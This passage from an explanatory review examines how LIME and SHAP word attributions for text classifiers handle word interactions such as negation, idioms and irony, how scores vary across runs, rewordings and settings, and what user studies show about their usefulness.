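The exact zero for "bad" depends on the scale. In log-odds, the Shapley values are 1.59 for "not" and −0.20 for "bad", so "bad" looks about an eighth as important as "not", which is still misleading.

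Real interactions can be much smaller. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) reports all four outputs from BART-Large-MNLI, a language model used to classify the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" by industry sector.

| Words present | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "AI" only | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" only | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

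The interaction is −0.07 for technology and −0.36 for finance. An equally weighted linear fit has an R² above 0.99 for technology and 0.91 for finance. Additive scores describe this model's response to these two words well, so they don't always fail on text. How much they miss depends on which words the text contains and how the model combines them.

### Idioms, irony, word order and repeated words

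Idioms cause a different error from negation. Suppose a classifier responds to "breath of fresh air" only when all four words are present, and the complete phrase raises the output by 0.4. The Shapley value divides this increase equally, so each word gets 0.1, and "of" scores as much as "fresh". Another word with a score of 0.15 would rank above all four, although the idiom as a whole raised the output more. If a longer idiom had the same total effect, each of its words would get an even smaller score.

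In a multi-word term, one word's score can depend on the others. Chen and Guo used FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, to rate a company statement on a scale from −1 to 1. "Earnings" scored 0.05 in a sentence about "strong" earnings and 0.34 in a nearly identical sentence about "stable" earnings. Chen and Guo explain that "strong" sounds positive by itself, but "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable. Neither score shows how "earnings" affects FinBERT's ratings in general.

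Irony also depends on a combination of words. In "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the interaction between the praise and the jibe is 8.78 − 8.45 + 3.03 − 0.69 = 2.67 log-odds in the logged outputs, even though DistilBERT misclassified the sentence. The interaction would be stronger in a classifier that recognized the irony. "Great" would raise the output in copies without the jibe and might lower it in copies with it. Its average effect could then be close to zero, like the score of "bad" above, and the explanation of a correct prediction would look stranger than the explanation of DistilBERT's mistake.

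LIME and SHAP mask words but never rearrange them. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words and have the same list of masks. A classifier that uses word order will return different outputs for the two phrases, so the scores will differ, but no score represents the order itself.

By default, LIME keeps or removes all occurrences of a word together, which can hide the word's effect. Removing "not" from "The plot is not bad, but the acting is not good" produces "The plot is bad, but the acting is good". The plot now sounds worse and the acting better, so the model's overall output may barely change, and "not" can score close to zero although it reverses both halves of the sentence. SHAP and LIME's alternative setting avoid this cancellation by treating each position separately, but each "not" still gets only one score to cover its effects with and without the adjective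 it negates.

### Context the model never received

In all these cases, a better method could find the missing context in the text. But meaning also depends on context outside the text, such as who wrote it, when, and in reply to what. "Nice work" is praise under a photo of a new bridge but ridicule under a photo of a collapsed one. A classifier that receives only the two words must return the same output for both. LIME and SHAP alter only those words, so they cannot show what the photo would have changed. Their explanation could be completely faithful to the classifier and still omit the reason its prediction was wrong.

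Chen and Guo gave FinBERT the same statement about stable earnings for two companies, and FinBERT scored it 0.61 for Amazon and 0.91 for Coca-Cola. They find the difference reasonable because investors want steadiness from a drinks company and growth from a technology company. The attribution for "earnings" also differed, at 0.36 for Amazon and 0.61 for Coca-Cola. FinBERT could respond to the company because its name was in the sentence. If the name had appeared only in a page header that the developers left out of the input, both companies would have received the same score and explanation.

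Developers can address missing context by giving the model the earlier messages in a thread, or the date. An explanation method can then remove these too and measure whether the model uses them. Tables have the same limitation, because a method can't score a column that the model never received. But a list of columns makes it fairly obvious that income, for example, is missing, whereas a comment on its own looks complete. Missing context matters a great deal when the same word is abusive from one speaker but not from another.

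### Models for which LIME is provably sensible

Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs for linear models and simple decision trees assume that the classifier's input is a list of word frequencies, adjusted so that words common across the whole collection count for less. The list does not record word order, so "not bad" and "bad not" are the same input. The proofs also require a large number of perturbations and do not cover LIME's option to show only the top words.

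A weak point of Mardaoui and Garreau's theory of LIME is the number of perturbations it requires, which rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and very steeply as the kernel narrows. They acknowledge that this number becomes unreasonable for long texts or narrow kernels. In their experiments, however, with LIME's default width and 5,000 perturbations, the scores for reviews of about 30 distinct words came close to the predicted ones. For linear models, they also assume that the kernel is infinitely wide and that no word dominates the text. A word's score is then about 1.36 times its coefficient multiplied by its adjusted frequency.

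Suppose a decision tree tests only whether certain words are present. It returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a long review and a wide kernel, theoretical formulas for LIME's scores give roughly 0.7 for "food", 0.2 each for "about" and "everything", and almost nothing for the other words. LIME finds the right three words, as the theory predicts, but the scores don't show that "about" and "everything" count only as a pair.

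The invented "not bad" classifier is a tree of the same type. Write N for 1 when "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and B likewise for "bad":

f = 0.5 − 0.1 N − 0.4 B + 0.8 N B.

Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's score for a word in a sum of models is the sum of the word's scores in each model, so we can treat the terms separately. Under the same conditions as before, each word in a product of two receives half the product's value. "Not" therefore scores −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, and "bad" scores −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. "Bad" can thus score zero under LIME as well as under the Shapley formula, and in reviews longer than two words. With LIME's default kernel width, each word's share of the product rises to about 0.63. "Not" then scores roughly 0.4 and "bad" roughly 0.1, so LIME would present "bad" as a mildly positive word.

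For decision trees, a word in a single product reliably scores higher than an irrelevant word. But when a tree combines terms with opposite signs, a word that strongly affects the output can score zero.

### Transformers and additive functions

BERT, DistilBERT and the GPT models are transformers, networks that combine information from different tokens through a step called attention. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot behave as a purely additive function of its tokens, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

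The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors that represent the tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If the text only repeats "perfect", all the vectors are identical, so their average is that same vector however many times the word appears. The network therefore returns the same output for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive function would add the word's score each time, so it cannot match the network on texts of every length. The same argument applies to networks with several layers.

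The proof assumes that the network has no information about each token's position. Real transformers have this information and could in principle use it to count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't use it to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they tested ordinary transformers to check. They built training texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight between −1.5 and 1.5, so that the correct log-odds were the sum of the weights. A simpler type of network learned the sum fairly well, but the transformers gave almost the same output however often "perfect" was repeated. The SHAP score for each "perfect" should have been 1.5. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

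Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive explanations can't describe a transformer's behaviour accurately. This goes further than the theorem, which covers all texts up to a given length. LIME and SHAP only need the model to be roughly additive across altered copies of one text. In the lending example, the technology output of BART-Large-MNLI, a transformer, was almost perfectly additive. The proof also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. Deleting words changes the length, but replacing them with a mask symbol usually doesn't. At a fixed length, a network that gave every token equal weight could produce an average that is a sum divided by a constant, which is additive. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for LIME's default than for SHAP's.

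The theorem also concerns a different failure from negation. It shows that a word's influence shrinks as other words join it, even if none of them changes its meaning. To capture this, Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s. It predicts the log-odds of a text as a weighted average of the values,

F = Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ exp(sᵢ).

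In one review, SLALOM gave "the" a positive value but a very low importance, meaning the word made the output positive on its own but had little effect beside other words. In a test that removed up to ten tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output, SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method. The comparison included LIME and KernelSHAP. SLALOM and SHAP did about equally well in a test that used only the ranking of the tokens, so additive scores may put words in a useful order even when they predict the output badly.

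SLALOM can't represent "not bad" either. In the invented example, each word lowers the output when added alone, so both words must have lower values than the neutral text, and no average of these values can reach 0.8. Leemann and colleagues state that the meaning of phrases and clauses is outside the method's scope.

### Scores for groups of words

A direct way to account for a missing interaction is to give it its own score. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends Shapley values to groups of words up to a chosen size. If the limit is two, each word's score is its effect when added to an empty text. Each pair's score is the four-term difference from the "not bad" calculation, averaged over different sets of other words that might already be present. For "not bad", the scores are −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.8 for the pair. With the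 baseline of 0.5, they reproduce all four outputs in the table.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to an older neural network trained on film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the score. They suggest using such results, which single-word scores cannot provide, to test models, since a network with no detectable interaction between a negation and the word it negates needs fixing.

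The index is hard to read because it scores every pair of words, and a text of nine words has 36 pairs, while one of 300 words has 44,850. The computation needed for an exact result also grows exponentially with the length of the text, so Dhamdhere and colleagues first used another method to select a few influential words and then looked for interactions only among those.

Even a score for a single pair of words is easy to misread. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example of a review containing both "bad" and "awful". Each word lowers the output, but the second adds little once the first is there. Together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction score is positive. A reader who sees that positive score is likely to think the classifier misunderstood the words.

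Tsang and colleagues' method, Archipelago, uses the four-term difference to find interactions but does not show it to the reader. It tests each pair of words twice, once with the rest of the text present and once with it blanked out, and merges overlapping interacting pairs into larger groups. It then scores each group by subtracting the baseline from the model's output for that group alone. "Not bad" becomes one unit with a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

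| Method | "not" | "bad" | "not bad" as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.7 | 0.4 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor index | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Archipelago | – | – | 0.3 |

Archipelago's single number is the easiest to understand, but it doesn't show that "not" reversed the effect of "bad". For a BERT classifier of film reviews, Tsang and colleagues compared each method's most extreme scores with people's ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago and 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index. These correlations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Archipelago's score is little more than the classifier's rating of the phrase in isolation, so its high correlation may mostly show that BERT rates short phrases well.

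Researchers also have to choose between rival definitions of an interaction score. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several and points out that scores from the older Shapley interaction index don't necessarily add up to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example with three features that have a joint effect c only when all three are present. Their index gives each of the three pairs c/3, for a total of c, while the older one gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. The two indices agree on "not bad" because only two words interact, but for longer phrases a reader needs to know which index produced the scores.

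*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) made the search practical for texts with about 1,000 parts, up from about 20 with earlier methods that scored interactions. It assumes that only a few interactions matter. Its masks are based on an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, so the pattern of outputs identifies those few interactions without testing every combination. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identified "never fails" as a double negative.

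SPEX also explained an error by GPT-4o mini more clearly than SHAP did. The model received the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, altered so that the trolley is rolling away from the five people on the track and nobody needs to pull the lever. It still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", but a developer can learn little from this. SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

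On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each part separately. By the researchers' formula, it needs roughly 38,000 model calls for a text of 1,000 parts, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer calls, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that it needs a tenth as many for similar faithfulness. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and that reading through the interactions it finds can be slow.

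It is also hard to check whether SPEX finds the right combinations. On questions that require facts from several documents, its interactions matched the sentences people had marked as necessary more closely than other interaction methods' did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* objects that the human annotations only list sentences, without showing how they relate, whereas SPEX's output describes how parts combine. The annotations can confirm that SPEX picked relevant material, but not that the model combined it the way SPEX reports.

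Additive scores also miss interactions in tables and images. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that for most of the influential pairs of columns, each column mattered less once the other was known. Kang and colleagues found that a dog and a basketball in a photograph contributed more together than separately to the caption "A dog playing with a basketball". The problem may be worse for text because one short word can reverse the effect of another, not just strengthen or weaken it, but neither study measured how often reversals occur in each kind of data.

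### Axioms drawn from financial language

Chen and Guo keep one score for each part of a text and defend it by asking whether the scores match what someone who knows the subject would expect, such as a positive score for a positive word. They use baseline Shapley values, which replace a removed phrase with a fixed neutral one chosen by the analyst, so "earnings" might become "financial statement". They state their expectations as axioms and prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy most of them. However, each axiom has a condition, and the phrase "not bad" violates nearly all of these conditions.

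| Axiom | Condition | "Not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful word gets a positive score | it never lowers the output, whatever the other words | fails: "not" and "bad" each lower it alone and raise it together |
| A stronger word gets a higher score | it gives at least as high an output in every context | fails for "good" and "bad" if "not good" rates below "not bad" |
| Scores follow diminishing or increasing effects | the words keep the same order in every context | fails for the same reason |
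| The more influential of two words scores higher | with only one of them present, it always gives at least as high an output | holds: 0.4 for "not" against 0.1 for "bad" |

Another axiom compares the same word in two different models, so it doesn't help explain one model's output. Chen and Guo also show that Shapley values can't support comparisons between different words in different models.

The one condition that holds requires "not" to score at least as high as "bad". Scores of 0.30 and 0 satisfy it, but so would 0.15 and 0.15, or 0.7 and −0.4. The Shapley values are consistent with every axiom in the table, yet a reader would still wrongly conclude from the zero that "bad" didn't matter.

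Chen and Guo argue that a method which behaves properly in cases we understand deserves more trust in cases we don't. This is reasonable when the two kinds of case are similar. Here, the cases we understand are defined as those where a word acts in the same direction in every context, and negation violates that condition. Good behaviour on "strong earnings" is therefore weak evidence that the method will behave properly on "not bad".

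The axioms are more useful if the analyst chooses the parts carefully. If "not bad" is a single part, it raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8, so the first condition holds and the axiom correctly requires a positive score. Chen and Guo's largest experiment does this by scoring whole sections of companies' annual reports, each describing a type of risk. However, someone must first decide which words belong together, and the axioms don't help with that decision.

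## How much the scores change from run to run

The "not bad" example has only four masks, so anyone can calculate its Shapley values exactly and get the same answer every time. Each extra word doubles the number of masks. At a hundredth of a second per query, an exact explanation would take almost three hours for a 20-word text and about 4 × 10²⁰ years for a 100-word text. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore try only a random sample of masks, and a different sample can give different scores.

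| Input | Possible masks | Largest share that 5,000 queries can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Table row with 12 columns | 4,096 | all |
| Text of 20 words | 1,048,576 | one in 210 |
| Text of 100 words | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | one in 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

Tables often avoid the problem because they have few columns. For models built from decision trees, the SHAP package also has a fast exact algorithm.

An estimate can be accurate even if it covers only a small share of the masks, just as a poll of 1,000 people can be accurate for a large country. If a model just added up the effects of individual words, a single random order would give the correct Shapley values. The choice of sample matters because words interact. In the film review from the first section, the praise raised the output more when it was added after the jibe than before it, and a program that tried only one order would report one of these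 effects instead of their average. In LIME and KernelSHAP, whatever the linear surrogate can't fit acts like noise that changes with each new sample of masks.

Longer texts also get fewer queries per word. With LIME's default settings, each word in a text of nine distinct words is the only one removed in about 62 of the altered copies. In a text of 100 distinct words, about 61 of the words are never removed on their own.

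### The same text run twice

The random seed is the number that determines which masks a program draws. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained BERT's predictions for 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs, running each explanation with five seeds and changing nothing else. They measured agreement between runs mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two runs rank the tokens identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also counted how many of the five highest-ranked tokens two runs shared.

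| Method | Rank correlation, reviews | Top five shared, reviews | Rank correlation, pairs | Top five shared, pairs | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 33.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 123.3 |
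| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 183.7 |

The last row uses the procedure that switches tokens on one at a time, which takes about 2,500 queries for a 100-token review.

Earlier studies typically used 25, 200 or 2,000 masks. Even with 2,000, rerunning the explanation of a review would replace about half of the top five tokens. The rank correlation may exaggerate the instability because it also counts swaps among tokens with scores near zero, but the top-five counts don't have this weakness. Stability fell as texts grew longer, and had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens.

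These results do not apply to SHAP's partition explainer. It works down a fixed tree instead of drawing random masks, so a rerun should give nearly the same scores. Hosted language models can also make the scores vary, because they can return different outputs for the same input. Chen and Guo check for this by comparing each part's rank in single runs with its rank after averaging the runs.

Scores for tables and images also change from run to run. *S-LIME* (2021) reports that even the top three features changed order across 100 LIME runs on one row of a breast cancer dataset. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's explanations of images often changed with the random seed.

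Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times on the same table rows, drawing 100 new background rows each time. On a credit dataset with ten columns, explanations of one neural network disagreed about the most important column in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. The 1,024 masks were enough to cover every subset of the ten columns, so the background rows probably caused most of the disagreement. On two smaller datasets, the most important column stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. For text, SHAP usually replaces masked words with a fixed symbol, which avoids the variation caused by drawing background rows. Explanations of text are therefore not always less stable than explanations of tables, though the length of text makes sampling the masks much harder.

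### The same text reworded

An explanation can also change when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Before testing this, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured how much LIME's explanations varied when the text stayed the same, in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* They compared explanations made with 1,000 to 7,000 samples against one made with the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82.0% for texts of about 11 tokens, 84.0% for 29 tokens and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 tokens.

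They then replaced a few words with close synonyms. One program chose the words and synonyms at random. Another searched for the replacements that would change the explanation most, without replacing the highest-ranked words or changing the predicted class. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, averaged here over DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa.

| Texts | Words counted as "top" | Rerun, no rewording | Random rewording | Searched rewording |
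|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Tweets | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

For film reviews and symptoms, random rewording changed the list barely more than rerunning LIME did. Much of what looks like sensitivity to wording is therefore LIME's sampling noise, and a study that doesn't measure this noise first will overstate the effect of wording. Rewording mattered more for tweets, where a single new word is a large part of the text. The last column shows close to the worst case, because the program looked for damaging synonyms. An ordinary paraphrase should usually change the list less.

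The worst case can still matter to a reader. In one description of symptoms, the program changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking of words.

The result also depends on how researchers compare two lists of words. The Jaccard index divides the number of words the lists share by the number of words that appear in either list. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "vomit" becomes "puked". The index counts this as one word lost and another gained, even though both words refer to the same symptom.

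In a test on LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a rewording counted as successful if it reduced the similarity between explanations to 50%. On tweets, the success rate was 88% using the Jaccard index, but zero when synonyms received credit. With a measure that gives most weight to the top-ranked words, the rate was 40% with or without credit for synonyms. Some of the instability is therefore real, but a poor measure can greatly exaggerate it. Some rewordings were also unnatural, such as changing "pain relievers" to "agony relievers".

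### The same text with different settings

Scores can also change when analysts choose different settings. Using more masks reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove these differences. In the "not bad" example, LIME's score for "bad" is zero with a very wide kernel and about 0.1 with the default one.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) compared five kernel widths, with 5,000 samples each, and scored the explanations for faithfulness.

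| Kernel width | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67.0 | 80.3 |
| 20 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| 25 (default) | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| 30 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| 35 | 70.0 | 80.6 |

A kernel width of 20 was clearly best for the film reviews, but the choice made little difference for hate speech, where the default did worst. An analyst could tune the width for each dataset, but would need a trustworthy measure of faithfulness to do so. Tables have the same problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that a column's score can change sign with the kernel width.

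The removal rule has a similar effect. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) calculated Shapley values for the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labelled negative. Lu replaced hidden words with either random words or words that fitted the rest of the sentence, varied the number of replacements, and compared the resulting rankings with a reference ranking. "Confusing" and "fun" generally ranked as the most influential words, although "plot" and "but" were often ranked incorrectly.

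A replacement word has its own effect on the prediction. The classifier gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability. When "practice" replaces "plot", restoring "plot" lowers the probability by 48 points, so "plot" looks like strong evidence against a negative label, although much of the difference comes from "practice". This example is one short review, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

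### The explainer or the model

When only the seed changes, the text and the model stay the same, so any change in the scores must come from the explainer unless the model's own outputs vary. Changes after rewording are harder to judge because the model may respond differently to the new words. For example, a classifier may have seen "vomit" thousands of times in training and "puked" hardly ever. If its response does differ, a faithful explanation should change too. The rewordings found by search kept the predicted class the same, but its probability could still change.

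Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. They tested LIME and two Shapley estimators on three kinds of neural network and four text datasets. In one condition, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the words, so the noise passed through the model. In the other, they left the input unchanged and added noise to the model's output probabilities. The word rankings changed more as the input noise grew, but output noise left them about as stable as before. They concluded that the model was probably the main source of fragile explanations.

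This is reasonable evidence that models contribute to the problem, but it doesn't rule out the explainers as another cause. If the same noise is added to every output, all the outputs shift together and the ranking stays the same, so the explainer passes the test almost automatically. The experiment also wasn't designed to measure the effect of drawing new masks, which Yang and colleagues found to be large.

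Retraining the model can change an explanation too. Hwang and colleagues compared this effect with that of rerunning SHAP, using tabular data. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, retraining generally caused more disagreement, while on datasets of about 45,000 rows, rerunning SHAP caused more. They did not test text, where the results could differ. They also found that a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation.

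Before rewording a text, the analyst can rerun the explanation of the original several times to find the range of its scores. If the reworded text's scores fall within that range, there is no reason to attribute the difference to the model. Otherwise, the analyst can compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

### What the fixes leave untouched

The simplest fix is to use more samples. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many queries. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that nobody has established a minimum number that guarantees stable LIME explanations. *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to determine when it has enough samples. Averaging several runs also reduces the error, and takes about as many queries as one larger run.

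Fixing the random seed takes no extra computation and makes a result reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but it only repeats the same draw, including its errors. Planning the masks is better, for instance by removing each word alone at least once or by drawing a set number of masks of each size. *Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose the masks. Planned masks can provide more information from the same number of queries, but a 100-word text still has too many possible masks to test them all.

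Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict Shapley scores directly from the text. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always gives the same scores for the same text. However, its rankings were often inaccurate, with a correlation with the reference scores of only 0.61 on reviews and 0.42 on sentence pairs. Preparing 5,000 reviews to train it would take about 255 hours at the speed in the table above.

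Other fixes also make the scores more stable but less accurate. *OptiLIME* (2020) shows that widening LIME's kernel steadies the scores but worsens the surrogate's fit near the original input. On tables, Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random background rows with a fixed summary of the data, which greatly reduced the differences between runs. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the credit dataset, the top three columns differed substantially from those calculated with all the background rows.

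Hwang and colleagues recommend running an explanation several times and reporting the spread. For text, this could mean giving each word a confidence interval and the share of runs in which it ranked in the top five. Readers could then see when the order of two words is uncertain. The interval covers only sampling error, though, not the effect of changing the kernel width or removal rule. Stable scores also don't rule out tampering with the explanations by whoever deploys the model.

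Stable scores can still mislead when a single score per word can't describe the model. For example, "bad" in "not bad" gets a score of zero in every run.

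## Tests of whether the explanations help people or match the model

Rerunning an explanation shows whether its scores are stable, but not whether they are right. To check that, researchers can show people the explanations and ask them to predict the model's output on other inputs, or use a program to compare the scores with the model's behavior. If LIME and SHAP explain text less well than tables or images, these tests should show it.

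### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the most direct test of this question. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and trained two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy. The students had to predict the networks' answers, including the wrong ones.

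In one version of the task, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then guessed its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again for the same new inputs. In the other version, they saw an input with its prediction and guessed the network's output for an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Any gain between the two rounds should come from the explanations.

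Hase and Bansal prevented two shortcuts. Students never saw an explanation of the input they were guessing about, because LIME's display includes the predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so a student who only judged whether a review was positive would score 50%.

They collected over 2,100 responses. Without explanations, students guessed correctly 62.67% of the time on reviews and 70.74% on income records. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to their accuracy, with 95% intervals.

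| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, top five words or columns | 0.99 ± 9.58 (p = .834) | 11.25 ± 8.83 (p = .014) |
| Anchor, an if-then rule | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 |
| Prototype, a similar known example | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision boundary, edits that flip the answer | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 |
| All four combined | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 |

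LIME clearly helped with the income records and had no detectable effect on the reviews, but the experiment does not establish that it helps more on tables than on text. The difference between the two effects is 11.25 − 0.99 = 10.26 points. If we treat the two groups as independent, the interval around that difference is roughly ±√(9.58² + 8.83²), or ±13 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −3 to 23 points. The interval for text alone reaches 10.6 points, so the benefit on text could be nearly as large as the one measured on tables.

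Even the result for tables is weaker evidence than its p-value of .014 would indicate on its own, because that is the lowest of ten p-values. If the explanations had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value that low. The other rows don't show that explanations generally help less with text either, since two of the five estimates are higher for reviews than for income records.

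The study also used only one set of reviews and one set of census records, which can't represent text and tables in general because results can differ a great deal between datasets of the same kind. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a rank correlation to measure how faithful explanations were on two tables. SHAP scored 0.626 on house prices and 0.290 on wine quality, and LIME scored 0.711 and 0.313. Hase and Bansal also tested neither SHAP nor images, and their networks were far simpler than current language models.

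Even if the gap is real, it might have little to do with removing words. Every census record has the same columns, so a student who learns from one explanation that education matters can use this on the next record, but one who learns that "bittersweet" mattered in a review may never see the word again. Patches of a photograph don't recur either, so if this is the reason for the gap, images should have the same problem.

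Another obstacle is that LIME's weights describe what happens when words are removed, while a test question may replace them. In one of the harder items, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to guess its answer for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The network rated the new sentence negative. LIME had listed the three words that changed, but with weights below 0.04 against a constant of 0.91, so nothing in the explanation suggested that changing them would matter. Students who had seen explanations of one kind or another gave only 7 correct responses out of 13. Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording.

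### Detectors of machine-written text

A later experiment, which also included SHAP, gave a worse result for LIME. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 students with a background in computer science to predict whether three detectors would label short documents as written by a person or by ChatGPT. The procedure resembled Hase and Bansal's first task.

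| Explanation | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after | "I understand why", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

LIME made people worse at predicting the detectors' outputs (p = .006), and SHAP's small gain could easily be chance (p = .551). Nobody repeated the task without explanations, so practice may have raised all the final scores, which makes the drop with LIME more striking.

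The comparison between LIME and SHAP is less clear. Participants saw LIME's ten top words but a SHAP score for every word, and each person saw only one method, so the length of the explanation may account for part of the difference. Schoenegger and colleagues also gave LIME only 500 or 1,000 perturbations, instead of the default 5,000, to match SHAP's running time. LIME's scores had an agreement of 0.136 between reruns, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some participants saw scores that another run would have changed.

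The task was also unusually hard to explain by pointing to individual words. Few people know which words make a document sound like ChatGPT, while most can tell which ones make a review negative. A detector may also respond to how often a construction appears. Schoenegger and colleagues consider these explanations useful for inspecting a model but advise against showing them to untrained users. Their experiment tested only text, so it can't show that text fares worse than tables or images.

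### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to score both LIME and SHAP on text, tables and images with the same measure. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) reviewed research on explanation methods and found only four publications that applied a method to all three kinds of data. Even those four may not have measured where the method works best.

The closest attempt is *M4*, a benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues (2023). They applied the same family of faithfulness measures to photographs and film reviews, using nine image models and five language models. They left out SHAP and tables, and they reported LIME's results only for text because they judged that LIME's use of patches would make the comparison with other methods on photographs unfair.

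The published scores couldn't have settled the question anyway. For each model, Li and colleagues reported how far each method scored above or below the average of the methods tested on that model. Even if every explanation of every language model were poor, the best method for each model would still get a positive score.

The benchmark does show that LIME can compete with other methods on text. LIME scored above average on four of the five language models and came first on the larger version of BERT, although it fell slightly below average on RoBERTa. Li and colleagues say it did well partly because two of their tests remove words, as LIME itself does, but they report that it was also among the best on their other measures.

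Other benchmarks cover one kind of data at a time, and they don't suggest that LIME and SHAP are reliable on tables or images. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that LIME had low faithfulness on tables with the settings tested, and that KernelSHAP was the least robust of three methods. For images, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that changing a test's settings can change which method scores best.

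A shared measure would not be enough for a fair comparison, because removing a tenth of the words from a review does a different amount of damage than removing a tenth of the patches from a photograph, regardless of the explanation. Researchers would also need to compare each explanation with random scores on the same input, and repeat this over many datasets and models for each type of data.

### Deleting the top-ranked words

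The most common automatic test removes the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the explanation has found the words the model depends on, the change should be large.

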